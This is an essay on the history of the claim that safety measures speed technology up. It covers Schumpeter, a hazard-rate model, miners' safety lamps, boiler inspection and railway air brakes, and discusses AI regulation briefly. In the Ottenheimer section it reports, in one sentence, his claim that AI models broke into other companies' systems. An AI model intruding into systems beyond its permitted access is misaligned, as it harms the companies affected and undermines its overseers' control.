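# The history of the claim that safety measures let technology move faster

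## The claim and the conditions under which it is true

People who build, fund or regulate a new technology often argue that safety measures speed it up. They usually compare these measures to a car's brakes, which let people travel faster because a driver who can stop is willing to drive fast. The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave a famous version of the idea in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1943; published in the United States in 1942). He wrote that there was no paradox in saying that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". Officials and business professors now make the same comparison for artificial intelligence (AI). It holds under some conditions and fails under others, and simple arithmetic is enough to distinguish them.

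Schumpeter's sentence comes from a chapter on monopolistic practices, not safety engineering. In it, he defended patents, secret processes, cartels and rigid prices against economists who thought they only reduced output. He compared a firm making a long-range investment in a changing industry to someone shooting at a target that moves jerkily. Such a firm will invest only if it can protect itself. If it cannot buy insurance or get a patent that works, it needs some other protection, such as prices high enough to write off its plant quickly, or spare capacity to use against rivals. Schumpeter argued that much of this behavior looks restrictive at any single moment but protects expansion over decades.

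The brakes in Schumpeter's comparison were restraints of trade, and they protected the investor. He was defending practices that firms already followed and critics already attacked, so this famous statement of the idea is also a justification. He acknowledged that many restrictive practices do the damage their critics allege, that an all-pervading cartel system might sabotage all progress, and that his argument was not a case against state regulation. He also conceded how little anyone knows about what would have happened without the restraints. That difficulty remains, because no one can observe the same case both with and without them.

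In July 2023 Arati Prabhakar, then President Biden's science adviser, told a conference that well-designed AI regulation "actually lets you go faster, once you know that you're in control", according to Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023). Harvard Business School professor Suraj Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Governance*, said that the fastest cars need the best brakes, and added that AI adoption is growing faster than people can work out which brakes it needs. That growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that brakes allow speed, because if adoption is outpacing the brakes, a lack of brakes is not what holds it back.

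### Four routes from safety to speed

The car comparison runs together at least four different mechanisms.

A safety measure can lift a physical limit. Some machines break or kill their users beyond a certain speed or load, and a device that removes the danger lets them run faster or carry more. The standard example is the distance a train needs to stop, which limits how fast it can safely run. This kind of gain doesn't require anyone's approval, but it happens only if the device works.

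A safety measure can also speed up a technology by helping its maker get permission to proceed. When a regulator withholds a licence, or an insurer refuses cover, until the maker produces evidence of safety, the pace depends on how dangerous the regulator or insurer believes the technology is. A measure that persuades them without reducing the danger will therefore help the maker get permission just as well.

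Safety measures can also speed adoption by increasing users' trust. Prabhakar made this argument too, saying in the same interview that AI will deliver its full power only once people come to trust it. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) similarly argued that clear rules, grounded in continuous evaluation, can increase trust and adoption. This effect again depends on whether people believe a product is safe, and they can be wrong about that.

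The last way safety measures can make technology move faster is by preventing interruptions. Accidents close mines, ground fleets and provoke bans. Suppose one plant makes 100 units a day but loses 30% of its days to accidents, while a more careful plant makes 80 and loses 5%. The careful plant averages 76 units a day, and the other averages 70. This argument is the closest to Schumpeter's reasoning, since he thought restraints on competition in a depression might produce steadier and greater growth than an uncontrolled rush "studded with catastrophes".

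"Faster" can also refer to either deployment, which means putting a finished technology to use, or development, which means making more capable versions. Brakes speed up deployment by letting cars cover more ground, but they don't necessarily make next year's car arrive sooner. In slides for a World Bank conference, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes separate speed limits on inventing AI methods, turning them into products and spreading those products through the economy. Easing one limit can leave the others unchanged, but the limits do interact. Narayanan argues that AI systems must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades, so slow adoption also slows innovation. A measure that speeds deployment could therefore indirectly speed development.

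The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, distinguishes three abilities in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). "Safety progress" is the ability to develop new capabilities safely, "risk evaluation" is the ability to track and forecast the danger, and "capability restraint" is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. People who say that brakes let a car go faster are usually talking about safety progress, although actual brakes exist to slow a car down, which is restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies should slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. Like people who make the brakes claim, he assumes that the right pace depends on the state of safety work, but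 he advises slowing down because he thinks the pace is already too high.

### A simple model

Let h be the hazard rate, meaning the expected harm per unit of use, such as deaths per million trips. Let v be the pace, here the number of units of use per year. Harm per year is then

H = h × v.

Accident rates matter because impressions of safety can mislead. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that researchers on organisations commonly cite aircraft carriers as models of reliability, although carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

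Suppose a safety measure divides h by k, and the pace then rises by a factor of m. Harm becomes (h/k) × (m × v), or m/k times its previous level. For example, a hypothetical transport system has 2 deaths per million trips and 50 million trips a year, and a new device makes each trip four times safer (k = 4).

| | Deaths per million trips | Million trips a year | Deaths a year | Safety gain spent on speed |
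|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the device | 2 | 50 | 100 | – |
| Pace unchanged (m = 1) | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | none |
| Pace doubles (m = 2) | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | one third |
| Pace quadruples (m = 4) | 0.5 | 200 | 100 | all of it |
| Pace rises sixfold (m = 6) | 0.5 | 300 | 150 | five thirds |

The last column is calculated from the others. At an unchanged pace, the device would have saved 75 lives a year. When the pace doubles, it saves 50, so the extra trips offset 25 of the 75. In general, the extra trips offset a share of (m − 1)/(k − 1) of the lives the device would have saved at the original pace.

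In every row below the first, each trip is four times safer for the passenger. In the bottom row, however, there are 50 more deaths in total than before the device existed. The 250 million extra trips may be worth 50 lives, but that is an argument about the benefits of travel, and it doesn't show that the device made the higher pace as safe as the old one.

The table takes the rise in pace as given. To find out whether the device caused it, suppose that the public, or a regulator acting for it, will put up with a certain amount of harm per year, H(tolerated). The tolerated pace is

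v* = H(tolerated) / h.

If people tolerate 100 deaths a year, v* is 50 million trips a year before the device and 200 million after it, so the device multiplies this limit by k. But demand, money, factories and trained staff also limit the pace, and the lowest limit is the one that binds. If the factories can supply vehicles for only 60 million trips a year, the pace rises from 50 million to 60 million, with 30 deaths a year. If they can supply vehicles for only 40 million, the device cuts deaths from 80 to 20 a year, but the pace stays at 40 million.

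A ceiling also does not bind if nobody enforces it. Operators who already run 80 million trips have exceeded v* if the public would accept the deaths from only 50 million. A new safety device may bring them back within what the public tolerates, but it cannot have caused a pace they reached before it existed.

The model implies that a safety measure can increase speed as much as possible without reducing total yearly harm, an uncomfortable result for advocates of the brakes claim. This happens when v* is the binding limit both before and after the measure and tolerated harm stays the same. The pace then rises until harm returns to its original level, so m equals k. People get both more speed and less total harm only if some other limit stops the rise early or the public becomes less tolerant of harm.

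### Three questions for every case

Anyone who meets the claim in a particular industry can test it by asking:

- Was safety the binding limit on pace, or did something else hold the technology back?
- Did the hazard rate really fall in use?
- Was the gain overspent, so that pace rose by more than the hazard rate fell (m greater than k)?

A safety measure does not always lower the hazard rate, because safety devices can themselves cause accidents. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the disaster. Dulac and colleagues take the Fermi case from *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that typical precautions add complexity and so may create new kinds of accident. They agree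 with him about redundancy, the practice of adding back-up parts, and accept that it also encourages risk taking, but they reject his wider pessimism. Engineers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or simplify a design, and such changes lower the hazard rate without adding parts that can fail. The kind of measure therefore matters a good deal when someone offers it as a reason to speed up.

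Legitimising use means citing a safety measure to justify a pace that the measure made neither possible nor safe. In such cases, safety was not the binding limit, and either the hazard rate did not fall or operators increased the pace by more than the safety gain allowed. The claim can also be partly true. If a measure lifts the binding limit and operators then increase the pace too much, the measure did make the technology faster, and only the promise of safety was false. If a measure cuts deaths in an industry whose growth is limited by a shortage of factories, it saves lives but does not speed up growth.

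This definition doesn't require bad faith. An engineer can be right that her device works and wrong about why the company is expanding. Managers can sincerely endorse safety while the schedule pressures their staff to compromise it. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch milestone for the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues cite these as a signal that milestones came first, whatever management said. Legitimising use is defined by what limited the pace and what happened to the harm, and an observer can establish both without knowing what anyone believed or intended.

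### How safety turns into tempo

Two bodies of research offer reasons to expect that people will spend at least part of any safety gain.

Risk compensation means that people behave less carefully because they feel better protected. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* defines it more strictly, as one behaviour that lowers the chance of a bad outcome and induces a second that raises it. The paper distinguishes this from risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a preferred level of perceived risk and act to restore it whenever protection lowers it. In the paper's model, people who judged their risks correctly would offset the whole safety gain under homeostasis, while compensation can offset any smaller share. The study found compensation "at best partial", in the words of its full title. *Wealth inhomogeneity applied to crash rate theory* credits the economist Sam Peltzman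 and others with introducing the idea of compensation in 1975, and Gerald Wilde with suggesting the name homeostasis in 1982. Studies of drivers have since reached different conclusions. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that engineering gains far outweighed the behavioural response, while *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that a decade of safety changes in Formula One left driver casualties unchanged.

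Carelessness of this kind lowers k. If a device makes each trip four times safer on the test track, but drivers respond with habits that make a trip 60% more dangerous, k falls from 4 to 2.5.

Organisations have their own version, which works mainly through m. The organisational consultant Larry Hirschhorn called it the law of stretched systems, which holds that "every system always operates at its capacity" and that people put any improvement to full use as soon as it arrives. The engineer David Woods restated the law in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice* (2002), writing that people exploit each improvement to reach "a new intensity and tempo of activity". He and Erik Hollnagel later made it part of their general account of how people work with machines. Woods's main illustration is a study of equipment in the 1991 Gulf War. Designers had meant the equipment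 to reduce fatigue and simplify the operators' tasks, but commanders used almost every advance to ask for more work, done faster and in more complex ways.

Hospitals have the same habit. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a surgical team that cancelled an operation after the patient was under anaesthetic, because no intensive care bed was free. Staff had got used to starting operations expecting that a bed would turn up. Better management and information systems had let hospitals keep fewer empty beds as a buffer.

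This evidence is all observational. Neither Woods nor Cook and Rasmussen measured m, and "every system always" is too strong. Air traffic control is a counterexample because, as Dulac and colleagues note, it keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. Slack seems able to survive where someone has the authority to defend it. The law is better read as a default for systems where no one has that authority, in which pace is likely to rise until it meets the next limit.

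Cook and Rasmussen explain how tolerated harm changes, which the simple model does not. Organisations work inside a margin of risk that they regard as acceptable. A painful and well-publicised accident moves the margin inwards suddenly. During long quiet periods it can drift gradually outwards, because people stray across it, nothing happens, and the new position becomes normal. An effective safety measure produces such quiet periods. If tolerated deaths in the invented transport system rose gradually from 100 to 150 a year, v* would rise to 300 million trips (the bottom row of the table), and everyone involved could believe they had stayed within the limits.

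### Where the model breaks

The formula treats h and v as independent, but often they are not, because haste can make each unit of use more dangerous. If doubling the pace also raises the danger per trip by half, then with k = 4 harm falls only to 75% of its old level instead of 50%. The formula is harder still to apply to development, where v would have to count new levels of capability per year and h the expected harm from each. No two levels are alike, so the record of the last one is a weak guide to the next.

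Some harm goes unobserved. Cook and Rasmussen stress that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the danger line lies, and when accidents are rare, that information comes late. Suppose a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses. After 1,000 uses there is a 90% chance that nobody has seen a failure, and an operator could easily conclude that a safety measure had worked when it had done nothing. The pace people tolerate then depends on a guess about h.

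Irreversible harm is a harder problem. Averages per year make sense when there is always another year in which to slow down, and tightening margins after an accident works only if people are still able to respond. H is the same for a thousand accidents that each kill one person and for a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills a million, but only the first gives people a chance to learn along the way.

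The model also adds up harm regardless of who suffers it. Operators who take the gains from speed while others bear part of the danger will choose a faster pace than the victims would, a problem that recurs in models of competing AI developers. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarises a similar argument Peltzman made about car safety rules, that deaths outside the car offset the lives saved inside. Perrow went further. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018), he held that societies should not use hazardous technologies, such as nuclear power, whose victims may not yet be born, because he thought failure was inevitable and its harm would far outweigh any economic gain. People not yet born have no say in how much harm is tolerated, so others set the limit v* for them.

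## Miners' lamps and steam boilers, 1815 to 1914

In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy invented a lamp that miners could carry into explosive gas. In *Evidence of J. Buddle before the Select Committee* (1829), the colliery manager John Buddle told the House of Lords that about as many miners were dying as before the lamp. He said owners had used it to work mines that nobody could have worked without it, but he didn't blame the lamp itself. Steam boilers also exploded and killed people, but insurers, and later state governments, gained a say in which boilers could run.

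Methane, which miners call firedamp, seeps out of coal. It can explode when it makes up about 5 to 15% of the air, according to Edwards in *The Miners' Safety Lamp*, and most explosions began at a candle flame. In 1812 an explosion at Felling colliery, near Gateshead, killed 92 men and boys. A society formed in Sunderland to prevent such accidents and asked Davy for help. Davy wrote in *On the Fire-Damp of Coal Mines* (1816) that explosions in the north of England were becoming more frequent and more destructive every year. The danger was therefore growing before anyone could use a safety lamp to justify it. Davy and George Stephenson, a colliery engineer later famous for his railways, independently devised similar lamps in the same months.

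### How the gauze works and how it fails

A flame spreads when burning gas heats the gas beside it enough to ignite it. Davy looked for a way to take that heat away. *Sir Humphry Davy and the coal miners of the world* (Thomas, 2015) describes how Davy timed a flame moving through a mixture of coal gas and air. The flame took a second to travel one foot in a tube a quarter of an inch wide, but he could not make the mixture explode at all in a tube a seventh of an inch wide. Metal tubes stopped flames better than glass ones, and Davy thought this was because metal conducts heat away faster.

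Wire gauze works like a sheet of very short, narrow metal tubes. Air and firedamp pass through the holes and burn inside the lamp, but the wire absorbs so much heat that the gas outside stays too cool to ignite. Firedamp needs more heat to ignite than coal gas does, which gives some margin of safety. The coarsest gauze Davy tried had 625 holes to the square inch, and it kept the flame from passing through even when the wire glowed red.

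The lamp protected miners only if every hole in its gauze was small. *A Few Words on the Nature and Utility* (1842), the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines' instructions for colliers, warned that one hole wider than a twenty-fourth of an inch made the lamp no safer than a naked candle. Much finer gauze would have given too little light to work by. The instructions also told colliers never to open the lamp underground to give a workmate a light or to smoke a pipe.

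An accident recounted on Shropshire Caving & Mining Club's *Old News items* page shows how easily a safety lamp could fail. A man working in explosive gas put out his lamp while trimming it and sent a boy to relight it in a safe part of the mine. Hurrying back, the boy fell on the corner of an iron rail plate, which burst a hole in the lamp's gauze, and the gas exploded at once. The boy died on the spot. The man died a few hours later, after telling Buddle what had happened.

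A draught could make even an undamaged lamp unsafe. According to Thomas, Davy recognised that air moving at six or seven feet a second, about the speed of a brisk walk, would blow the flame against the gauze, making the gauze hot enough to ignite the gas outside. He recommended shields and double gauze. But The Spectator's *Report of the South Shields Committee on Accidents in Coal Mines* (1843) quotes a witness with long experience of mines who had never heard of this danger until Buddle mentioned it to a parliamentary committee. The lamp's weakness in moving air also put it in conflict with the other main protection against firedamp, since ventilation clears gas out of a mine by moving air through it.

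### The coal that the lamp made available

Before the safety lamp, miners in the most gaseous places worked by the light of a steel mill, a toothed wheel that a boy turned against a flint to throw off sparks. It gave little light and could itself set off an explosion. Smiles reports in *Lives of George and Robert Stephenson* that owners abandoned some of the best pits, and that under the old methods they could extract only about a third of the coal.

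Buddle saw the lamp's commercial value from the start. In June 1816, after three months of daily use in his collieries, he wrote to Davy that it would prolong the national supply of coal. In 1829 he told the Lords that many collieries existed only because of the lamp, and that owners had reopened old ones "producing the best coals". The lamp also let miners remove pillars, the blocks of coal they had left standing to support the roof.

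Owners could work the Bensham seam at Wallsend only with the Davy lamp. Buddle called the seam dangerous and said it needed the utmost care. An explosion there killed 52 people in 1821. Work continued, and another explosion killed 102 men and boys in 1835. At the inquest into the second explosion, the coroner told the jury that it was not for them to judge whether working the seam at all was wise.

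Safety was the limiting factor in seams like this one, and the lamp removed that limit. Its effect on the output of the whole coalfield is less certain. Canals and steam engines were also enlarging the market for coal, and Buddle told the Lords in the same evidence that colliers could have earned more if there had been work for them. If demand limited total output in 1829, the lamp may have moved some production from safer seams with poorer coal to dangerous seams with better coal.

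### What the 1835 committee found

In 1835 a Select Committee of the House of Commons investigated accidents in mines. Its best-known figures are 447 deaths in the eighteen years before the safety lamp and 538 in the eighteen years after it. *Coal Mines Inspection*, a nineteenth-century history of mining law, gives the same numbers and quotes the committee's admission that it had "failed in obtaining accurate information" on lives lost. The returns it received were defective, and many counties sent none.

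The undercount was probably worse for the earlier period. Coroners did not usually hold inquests on miners until about 1814, when the Sunderland society pressed the magistrates to act, but they held them very often afterwards. Better records could therefore explain part, and conceivably all, of the increase. Single disasters also greatly affect totals this small. The two periods differ by 91 deaths, one fewer than the Felling explosion killed. The 102 deaths at Wallsend came while the committee was sitting, apparently too late for its count.

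Taken at face value, the figures mean that deaths rose by 20%, from about 25 a year to 30. The committee attributed the rise to greater output, larger workings and the opening of seams with more gas. Deaths per ton fell if output grew by more than 20% between the two periods. Growth that large seems likely, because United Kingdom output had grown by half between 1800 and 1816, from 10 million tons to 15 million.

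James (2015), in *Safety Underground*, reports that deaths per million tons in the north-east rose steeply until about 1815, fell equally steeply afterwards, and then declined gradually apart from a bad year in 1844. The lamp looks more effective when later death rates are compared with the peak around 1815 than with the whole eighteen years before its introduction. Deaths per ton would have halved between the committee's two periods only if output had risen to 2.4 times its earlier level.

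If the counts are roughly right, at least as many miners died in the coalfield after the lamp was introduced as before, which supports its critics, but fewer died per ton of coal, which supports its defenders. Buddle's account explains both results: owners used roughly the whole safety gain to do more dangerous work (m about equal to k, in the terms of the simple model). He was hardly a neutral witness, because he managed some of the mines and his explanation absolved both the lamp and its users of blame. But he was also conceding that the owners had used the lamp's benefit to get more coal rather than to reduce deaths.

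A miner would have cared more about deaths per worker. Buddle estimated that collieries on the Tyne and Wear employed 21,000 people in 1829, so 30 deaths a year would be about one for every 700 workers. He gave no comparable figure for the years before the lamp.

The committee also tested the lamps in a laboratory at London University. Smiles reports that both the Davy and the Stephenson lamp failed severe tests by a Dr Pereira, who called the Davy lamp "decidedly unsafe" in a current of explosive gas. A newer lamp by Upton and Roberts passed. Mine owners had readily adopted an earlier lamp that opened up more coal. Five years after the tests, however, not one northern mine had adopted the Upton and Roberts lamp, according to The Spectator's account of a local investigation in South Shields. The lamp went out at a sudden movement or a slight increase in foul air, and the South Shields investigators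 thought that forcing mines to use it would seriously reduce output.

The 1835 committee thought some mine owners should be compelled to use safety lamps but proposed neither a law nor government inspection. A Royal Commission that sat from 1879 to 1886 stressed that the older, unshielded Davy and Stephenson lamps were unsafe. Science Museum Group's *Safety lamp* page notes that many mines still used them.

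### Whether the lamp displaced ventilation

The South Shields investigators, local men who spent three years on their inquiry after an explosion killed 51 people nearby, concluded that owners had relied on the lamp "beyond all reasonable bounds" and comparatively neglected ventilation, which the investigators considered far more important. In one colliery, a single shaft less than 14 feet wide ventilated at least 70 miles of passages. Owners had avoided the expense of sinking more shafts.

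If they were right, the lamp lowered one risk but raised another by letting owners postpone spending that protected everyone underground, including anyone near a damaged lamp.

Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the charge that owners used the lamp as a substitute for better ventilation. In 1813 Buddle circulated at most 7,200 cubic feet of air a minute through the gassy collieries in his care and thought that more mechanical ventilation would do no good. By 1829 he considered 18,000 cubic feet necessary in one of them. Ventilation therefore improved in at least one well-run colliery after the lamp arrived, although the workings had grown too. Some other owners had no safety spending for the lamp to displace. Museum Wales' *Children in Coal Mines*, which reproduces the findings of an 1842 commission, describes many mines where owners appeared to spend nothing on safety.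 The lamp gave owners a reason to delay better ventilation, but the evidence does not establish how many would have paid for it otherwise.

Better ventilation was available. According to Hansard, the Earl of St Germans told the Lords in June 1849 that a steam-driven system had increased the ventilation of one northern colliery by half. Its inventor had explained the plan to the 1835 committee, but no mine had tried it for more than a decade. In the same debate Lord Wharncliffe cited a British inspector's report on Belgium, where government engineers inspected the mines. Output there had risen by 20% and fatal accidents had fallen by 20%, so fatal accidents per ton had fallen by a third. Other changes may have contributed, but the northern coalfield had not managed to produce more coal with fewer total accidents. Parliament introduced inspection of mine safety in 1850.

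### Boilers: inspection, insurance and permission to operate

Buddle also told the Lords that nobody could insure a coal mine against fire, water or any other accident. A mine owner therefore had no insurer to satisfy before opening a dangerous seam, whereas owners of steam boilers eventually had to satisfy one.

In the United States, the law came first. In 1838, after a series of steamboat explosions, Congress made owners submit their boilers to inspection twice a year and let courts treat an explosion as evidence of negligence. But the law didn't define a safe boiler, so inspectors had no standard to apply. A stronger law in 1852 limited steam pressure, created a federal inspection service and required engineers and pilots to hold licences. It also required inspectors to test boilers by pumping them full of water at high pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler leaks or splits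 under this test instead of exploding. These laws covered passenger steamboats but not factory boilers.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring boilers in 1866 and made inspection a condition of cover. An invented example shows why this could pay. Suppose one boiler in 500 explodes each year and each explosion costs $20,000. An insurer must charge at least $40 a boiler to cover its losses. If a $10 inspection reduces explosions to one in 2,000, losses fall to $10 a boiler, and the insurer can offer both inspection and cover for $20. The owner saves money by accepting inspection, and the insurer can refuse the worst boilers or charge more for them.

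Insurance leaves two gaps. An owner can run a bad boiler without insurance, and an insurer counts only the losses it has to pay. If a policy covers the building but not the workers, the insurer has no financial reason to protect their lives. A law that requires a certificate to operate a boiler closes the first gap, and it can reduce the second by setting a standard that doesn't depend on the insurer's costs.

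On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 workers and injuring 150. The factory had fired up an old backup boiler while its newer one was under repair. Investigators blamed a crack hidden in a lap joint, where two plates overlapped. Inspectors could easily miss such a crack, so safety required rules on how boilers were built as well as inspections. In response to the disaster, Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907 and began writing those rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set up a committee in 1911 and published a code in 1914, which states then adopted one by one. Engineers now wrote the standard, insurance companies supplied many of the inspectors, and the state could shut down a boiler that lacked a certificate.

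### Did steam power wait for the code?

In August 2026 the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer used this history to argue for regulating AI. A podcast had presented him as wanting AI to slow down, and he replied in *No Brakes, No Speed*, a post on his blog flyingpenguin, that inspection makes speed possible. "Steam power scaled after the regulation code", he wrote, because factory owners, insurers and towns could then trust a boiler they had not built.

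The lack of a boiler code plainly did not hold back steam power in US manufacturing, which grew almost twelvefold before ASME formed a committee to write one. Census figures put it at about 1.2 million horsepower in 1870, 2.2 million in 1880 and 14 million in 1909. Growth was much slower over the next decade, reaching about 17 million by 1919. The code did not cause that slowdown. Factories were switching to electric motors and buying power from central stations, many of which ran on steam.

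Explosion counts also complicate his account. Ottenheimer is right that hundreds of boilers exploded each year before the code. Hartford's annual lists recorded fewer than 200 explosions a year in the early 1880s and more than 400 in 1905. Over the same period, steam power in factories grew almost fivefold, so explosions per unit of power seem to have fallen well before 1914. The comparison is rough because the lists included boilers outside factories and later engines got more power from each boiler. Ottenheimer gives no count for the years after 1914. A fall in those years would suggest that the code made boilers safer, but it wouldn't show that the code sped anything up.

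He says that boilers inspected by Hartford failed at a fraction of the usual rate and that this helped markets expand, four decades before Massachusetts legislated. If so, private inspection accounts for part of the growth that he attributes to the code. But the lower failure rate may not be entirely due to inspection. Hartford could turn away dangerous boilers, and careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, so its customers would have had fewer explosions even if the inspections had achieved nothing.

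Ottenheimer is more persuasive about the burden of repeated checks. One trusted certificate can replace separate examinations by every buyer, insurer and town, and a shared code spares manufacturers from building to different rules in each state. This could speed up sales even if checking was not what limited steam power as a whole. He applies the same reasoning to AI agents, and wants independent inspectors to certify each system before anyone may run it. He says that after AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, each customer began doing its own security audit, and that this repeated work slows adoption. He offers no figures for that delay or for how long certification would take.

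## Railway brakes and ships' radar, 1869 to 1956

Railway brakes are the clearest case of a safety measure that can lift a physical limit on pace, meaning the speed and number of trains and ships in service. But trains were running too fast for their brakes to stop them safely long before better brakes existed, and many companies were slow to fit the new ones. Radar later let ships detect one another in fog, but ships with radar still ran fast and collided.

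### From hand brakes to air brakes

Until about 1870 most trains stopped much as they had in 1830, with the driver blowing a whistle and brakemen turning handwheels on separate carriages. Inventors wanted a continuous brake, which would let the driver slow every carriage at once. George Westinghouse, who patented about four hundred inventions (Prout, *A Life of George Westinghouse*, 1921), took out his first air brake patent in 1869. A pump on the locomotive sent compressed air through a pipe to each carriage, where it pressed blocks against the wheels.

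In this first version, if the pipe burst or the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brakes stopped working. In 1872 Westinghouse reversed the arrangement. In his automatic brake, each carriage carries its own tank of compressed air, and the driver keeps the pipe under pressure while the train is running. When pressure in the pipe drops, a valve on each carriage lets air from the tank apply the brakes. The driver lowers the pressure to stop the train, but a leak or a broken coupling also lowers it and stops the train.

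Two English derailments illustrate the difference an automatic brake could make. In November 1876 a carriage of a Scotch express left the rails near Heeley at about 60 miles an hour. The train broke apart, the automatic brake stopped the rear carriages, and nobody died. Four months later an express without an automatic brake derailed near Morpeth at about 25 miles an hour. The carriages ran into one another and five passengers died.

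### What the Newark trials measured

In 1875 a Royal Commission tested eight brakes on a line near Newark, England. Charles Francis Adams, who had been a Massachusetts railroad commissioner for ten years, describes the trials in *The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter of his *Notes on Railroad Accidents* (1879). Each brake had its own train of a locomotive and thirteen cars, and the engineers made about seventy runs in six days. With hand brakes alone, trains averaging 47 miles an hour took about 1,120 yards to stop. Westinghouse's automatic brake easily outperformed the others. From its results, the Commission concluded that a train travelling at 50 miles an hour on level ground should be able to stop within 275 yards.

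That figure was a standard rather than a measured average, but it was achievable. In the North Eastern Railway's 1877 trials, trains stopped from 50 miles an hour in an average of about 217 yards.

A moving train's energy grows with the square of its speed, and brakes that apply a steady force need a distance proportional to that energy. If a train stops in distance D from speed V, then from another speed v it needs

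d = D × (v / V)².

The Newark figures then give these stopping distances:

| Speed (miles an hour) | Hand brakes (yards) | 1875 standard (yards) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 456 | 99 |
| 40 | 811 | 176 |
| 50 | 1,268 | 275 |
| 60 | 1,825 | 396 |

If a driver can see 500 yards of track ahead, the highest speed from which the train can stop in time is about 31 miles an hour with hand brakes (47 × √(500/1,120)) and about 67 under the new standard (50 × √(500/275)). The safe speed only a little more than doubled, although stopping power rose more than fourfold.

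A company could use this improvement for safety or for speed. A train that stayed at 31 miles an hour would now stop in about 110 yards, leaving 390 to spare. A train going 67 would have no margin, and if its brakes failed, it would hit an obstacle with more than four times the energy it would have at 31.

The formula also underestimates how far fast trains travel before stopping. It leaves out the distance a train covers before the driver reacts, and it does not account for brake blocks gripping less well at high speed. Prout reports that Westinghouse noticed marked differences in friction while testing brake blocks and raised the subject with British mechanical engineers in the winter of 1877–78.

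### Signals and the number of trains

A driver also has to know when to brake. Early railways often kept trains apart by time, which gave no protection if the train in front stopped. Adams recounts a collision in December 1832 at Rainhill station, on the line between Liverpool and Manchester. In dense fog, a train ran into one that had left Manchester 45 minutes earlier and was standing at the station. People on the standing train first saw the other train when it was 150 yards away, and one passenger died.

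Block signals keep trains apart by distance. The railway company divides the line into sections, called blocks, and normally admits only one train to each. A train running at 30 miles an hour occupies a five-mile block for ten minutes, so at most six trains can pass in an hour. If the company divides the same stretch into one-mile blocks and keeps each train two blocks behind the one in front, a train can pass every four minutes, or fifteen an hour (ignoring the length of the trains).

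Each block must be long enough for a driver who passes a warning signal to stop before the next one. At 50 miles an hour, a hand-braked train needs nearly three quarters of a mile to stop. Better brakes therefore allow shorter blocks and more trains, as well as higher speeds.

Junctions limit traffic too. Interlocking connects the levers that work the signals and movable rails, so a signalman cannot give two trains conflicting routes. Trains can then pass through a busy junction without stopping to check that the way is clear.

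### Speed came before better brakes

Trains ran fast before Westinghouse invented his brake. On the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830, a locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson. Another locomotive carried him seventeen miles in twenty-five minutes to get help, averaging about 41 miles an hour. At that speed, a train with hand brakes as good as those at Newark would have needed almost half a mile to stop.

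Early admirers of the air brake did not always present it as a way to go faster. Adams, who discussed it in a book about accidents, wanted railroads to adopt it, along with interlocking and electric signals, because of its value to the travelling public. *Men of Initiative* (1913), a newspaper profile of Westinghouse, reversed cause and effect, saying that heavy traffic and higher speeds than anyone had expected made it imperative to give the driver control of the whole train. Fast trains were already running by the time Prout's biography of Westinghouse linked brakes and signals to progress in transportation in its closing chapter.

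British companies were slow to fit the new brakes. In August 1877 the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, complained that they had not even tried to agree on what a good continuous brake should do. According to Adams, each company was fitting whichever brake its officers owned or had invented. When a carriage moved onto another company's line, its crew often had to go back to hand brakes, which were in worse condition than before.

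The Board listed its requirements, including that the brake should apply itself in an accident. Many railway managers preferred the Smith vacuum brake, which failed three of the requirements but was simple and cheap. The London and North Western's locomotive superintendent part-owned another brake, which the company had fitted to 2,052 carriages by June 1879, despite an official warning that those in charge would bear a heavy personal responsibility for any accident that an efficient brake might have prevented.

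At the end of 1878, only about a sixth of British passenger locomotives had continuous brakes of any kind. Companies had equipped 127 of roughly 4,000 in the previous six months, and at that rate equipping the whole fleet would have taken almost sixteen years. Adams, who reports these counts, openly favoured the Westinghouse brake, but the counts come from official returns.

If poor brakes had been the main limit on passenger traffic, railway companies would have had a strong commercial reason to replace them, as colliery owners had to adopt Davy's lamp. Their delay suggests that they could already run most of the trains they wanted. The dispute over which brake to buy also explains some of the delay, since nobody wanted to pay for equipment that the government might soon reject.

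Adams also worried about how crews would behave with brakes that did not apply automatically. He thought such a brake worked so reliably that it inspired "fatal confidence". He supposed that it failed ten times in a thousand and that luck prevented a disaster in nine of those ten. He was describing people who came to depend on protection that occasionally failed, almost a century before economists wrote about risk compensation.

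### Freight trains and the Safety Appliance Act

American freight railroads had more to gain from better brakes. Brakemen rode on top of the cars to turn the handwheels, and workers stood between moving cars to join them with an iron link and pin. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* explains that Westinghouse adapted his brake for long freight trains in about 1887, roughly when Eli Janney's automatic coupler became available. Railroads began fitting both after 1888 because they raised productivity as well as safety.

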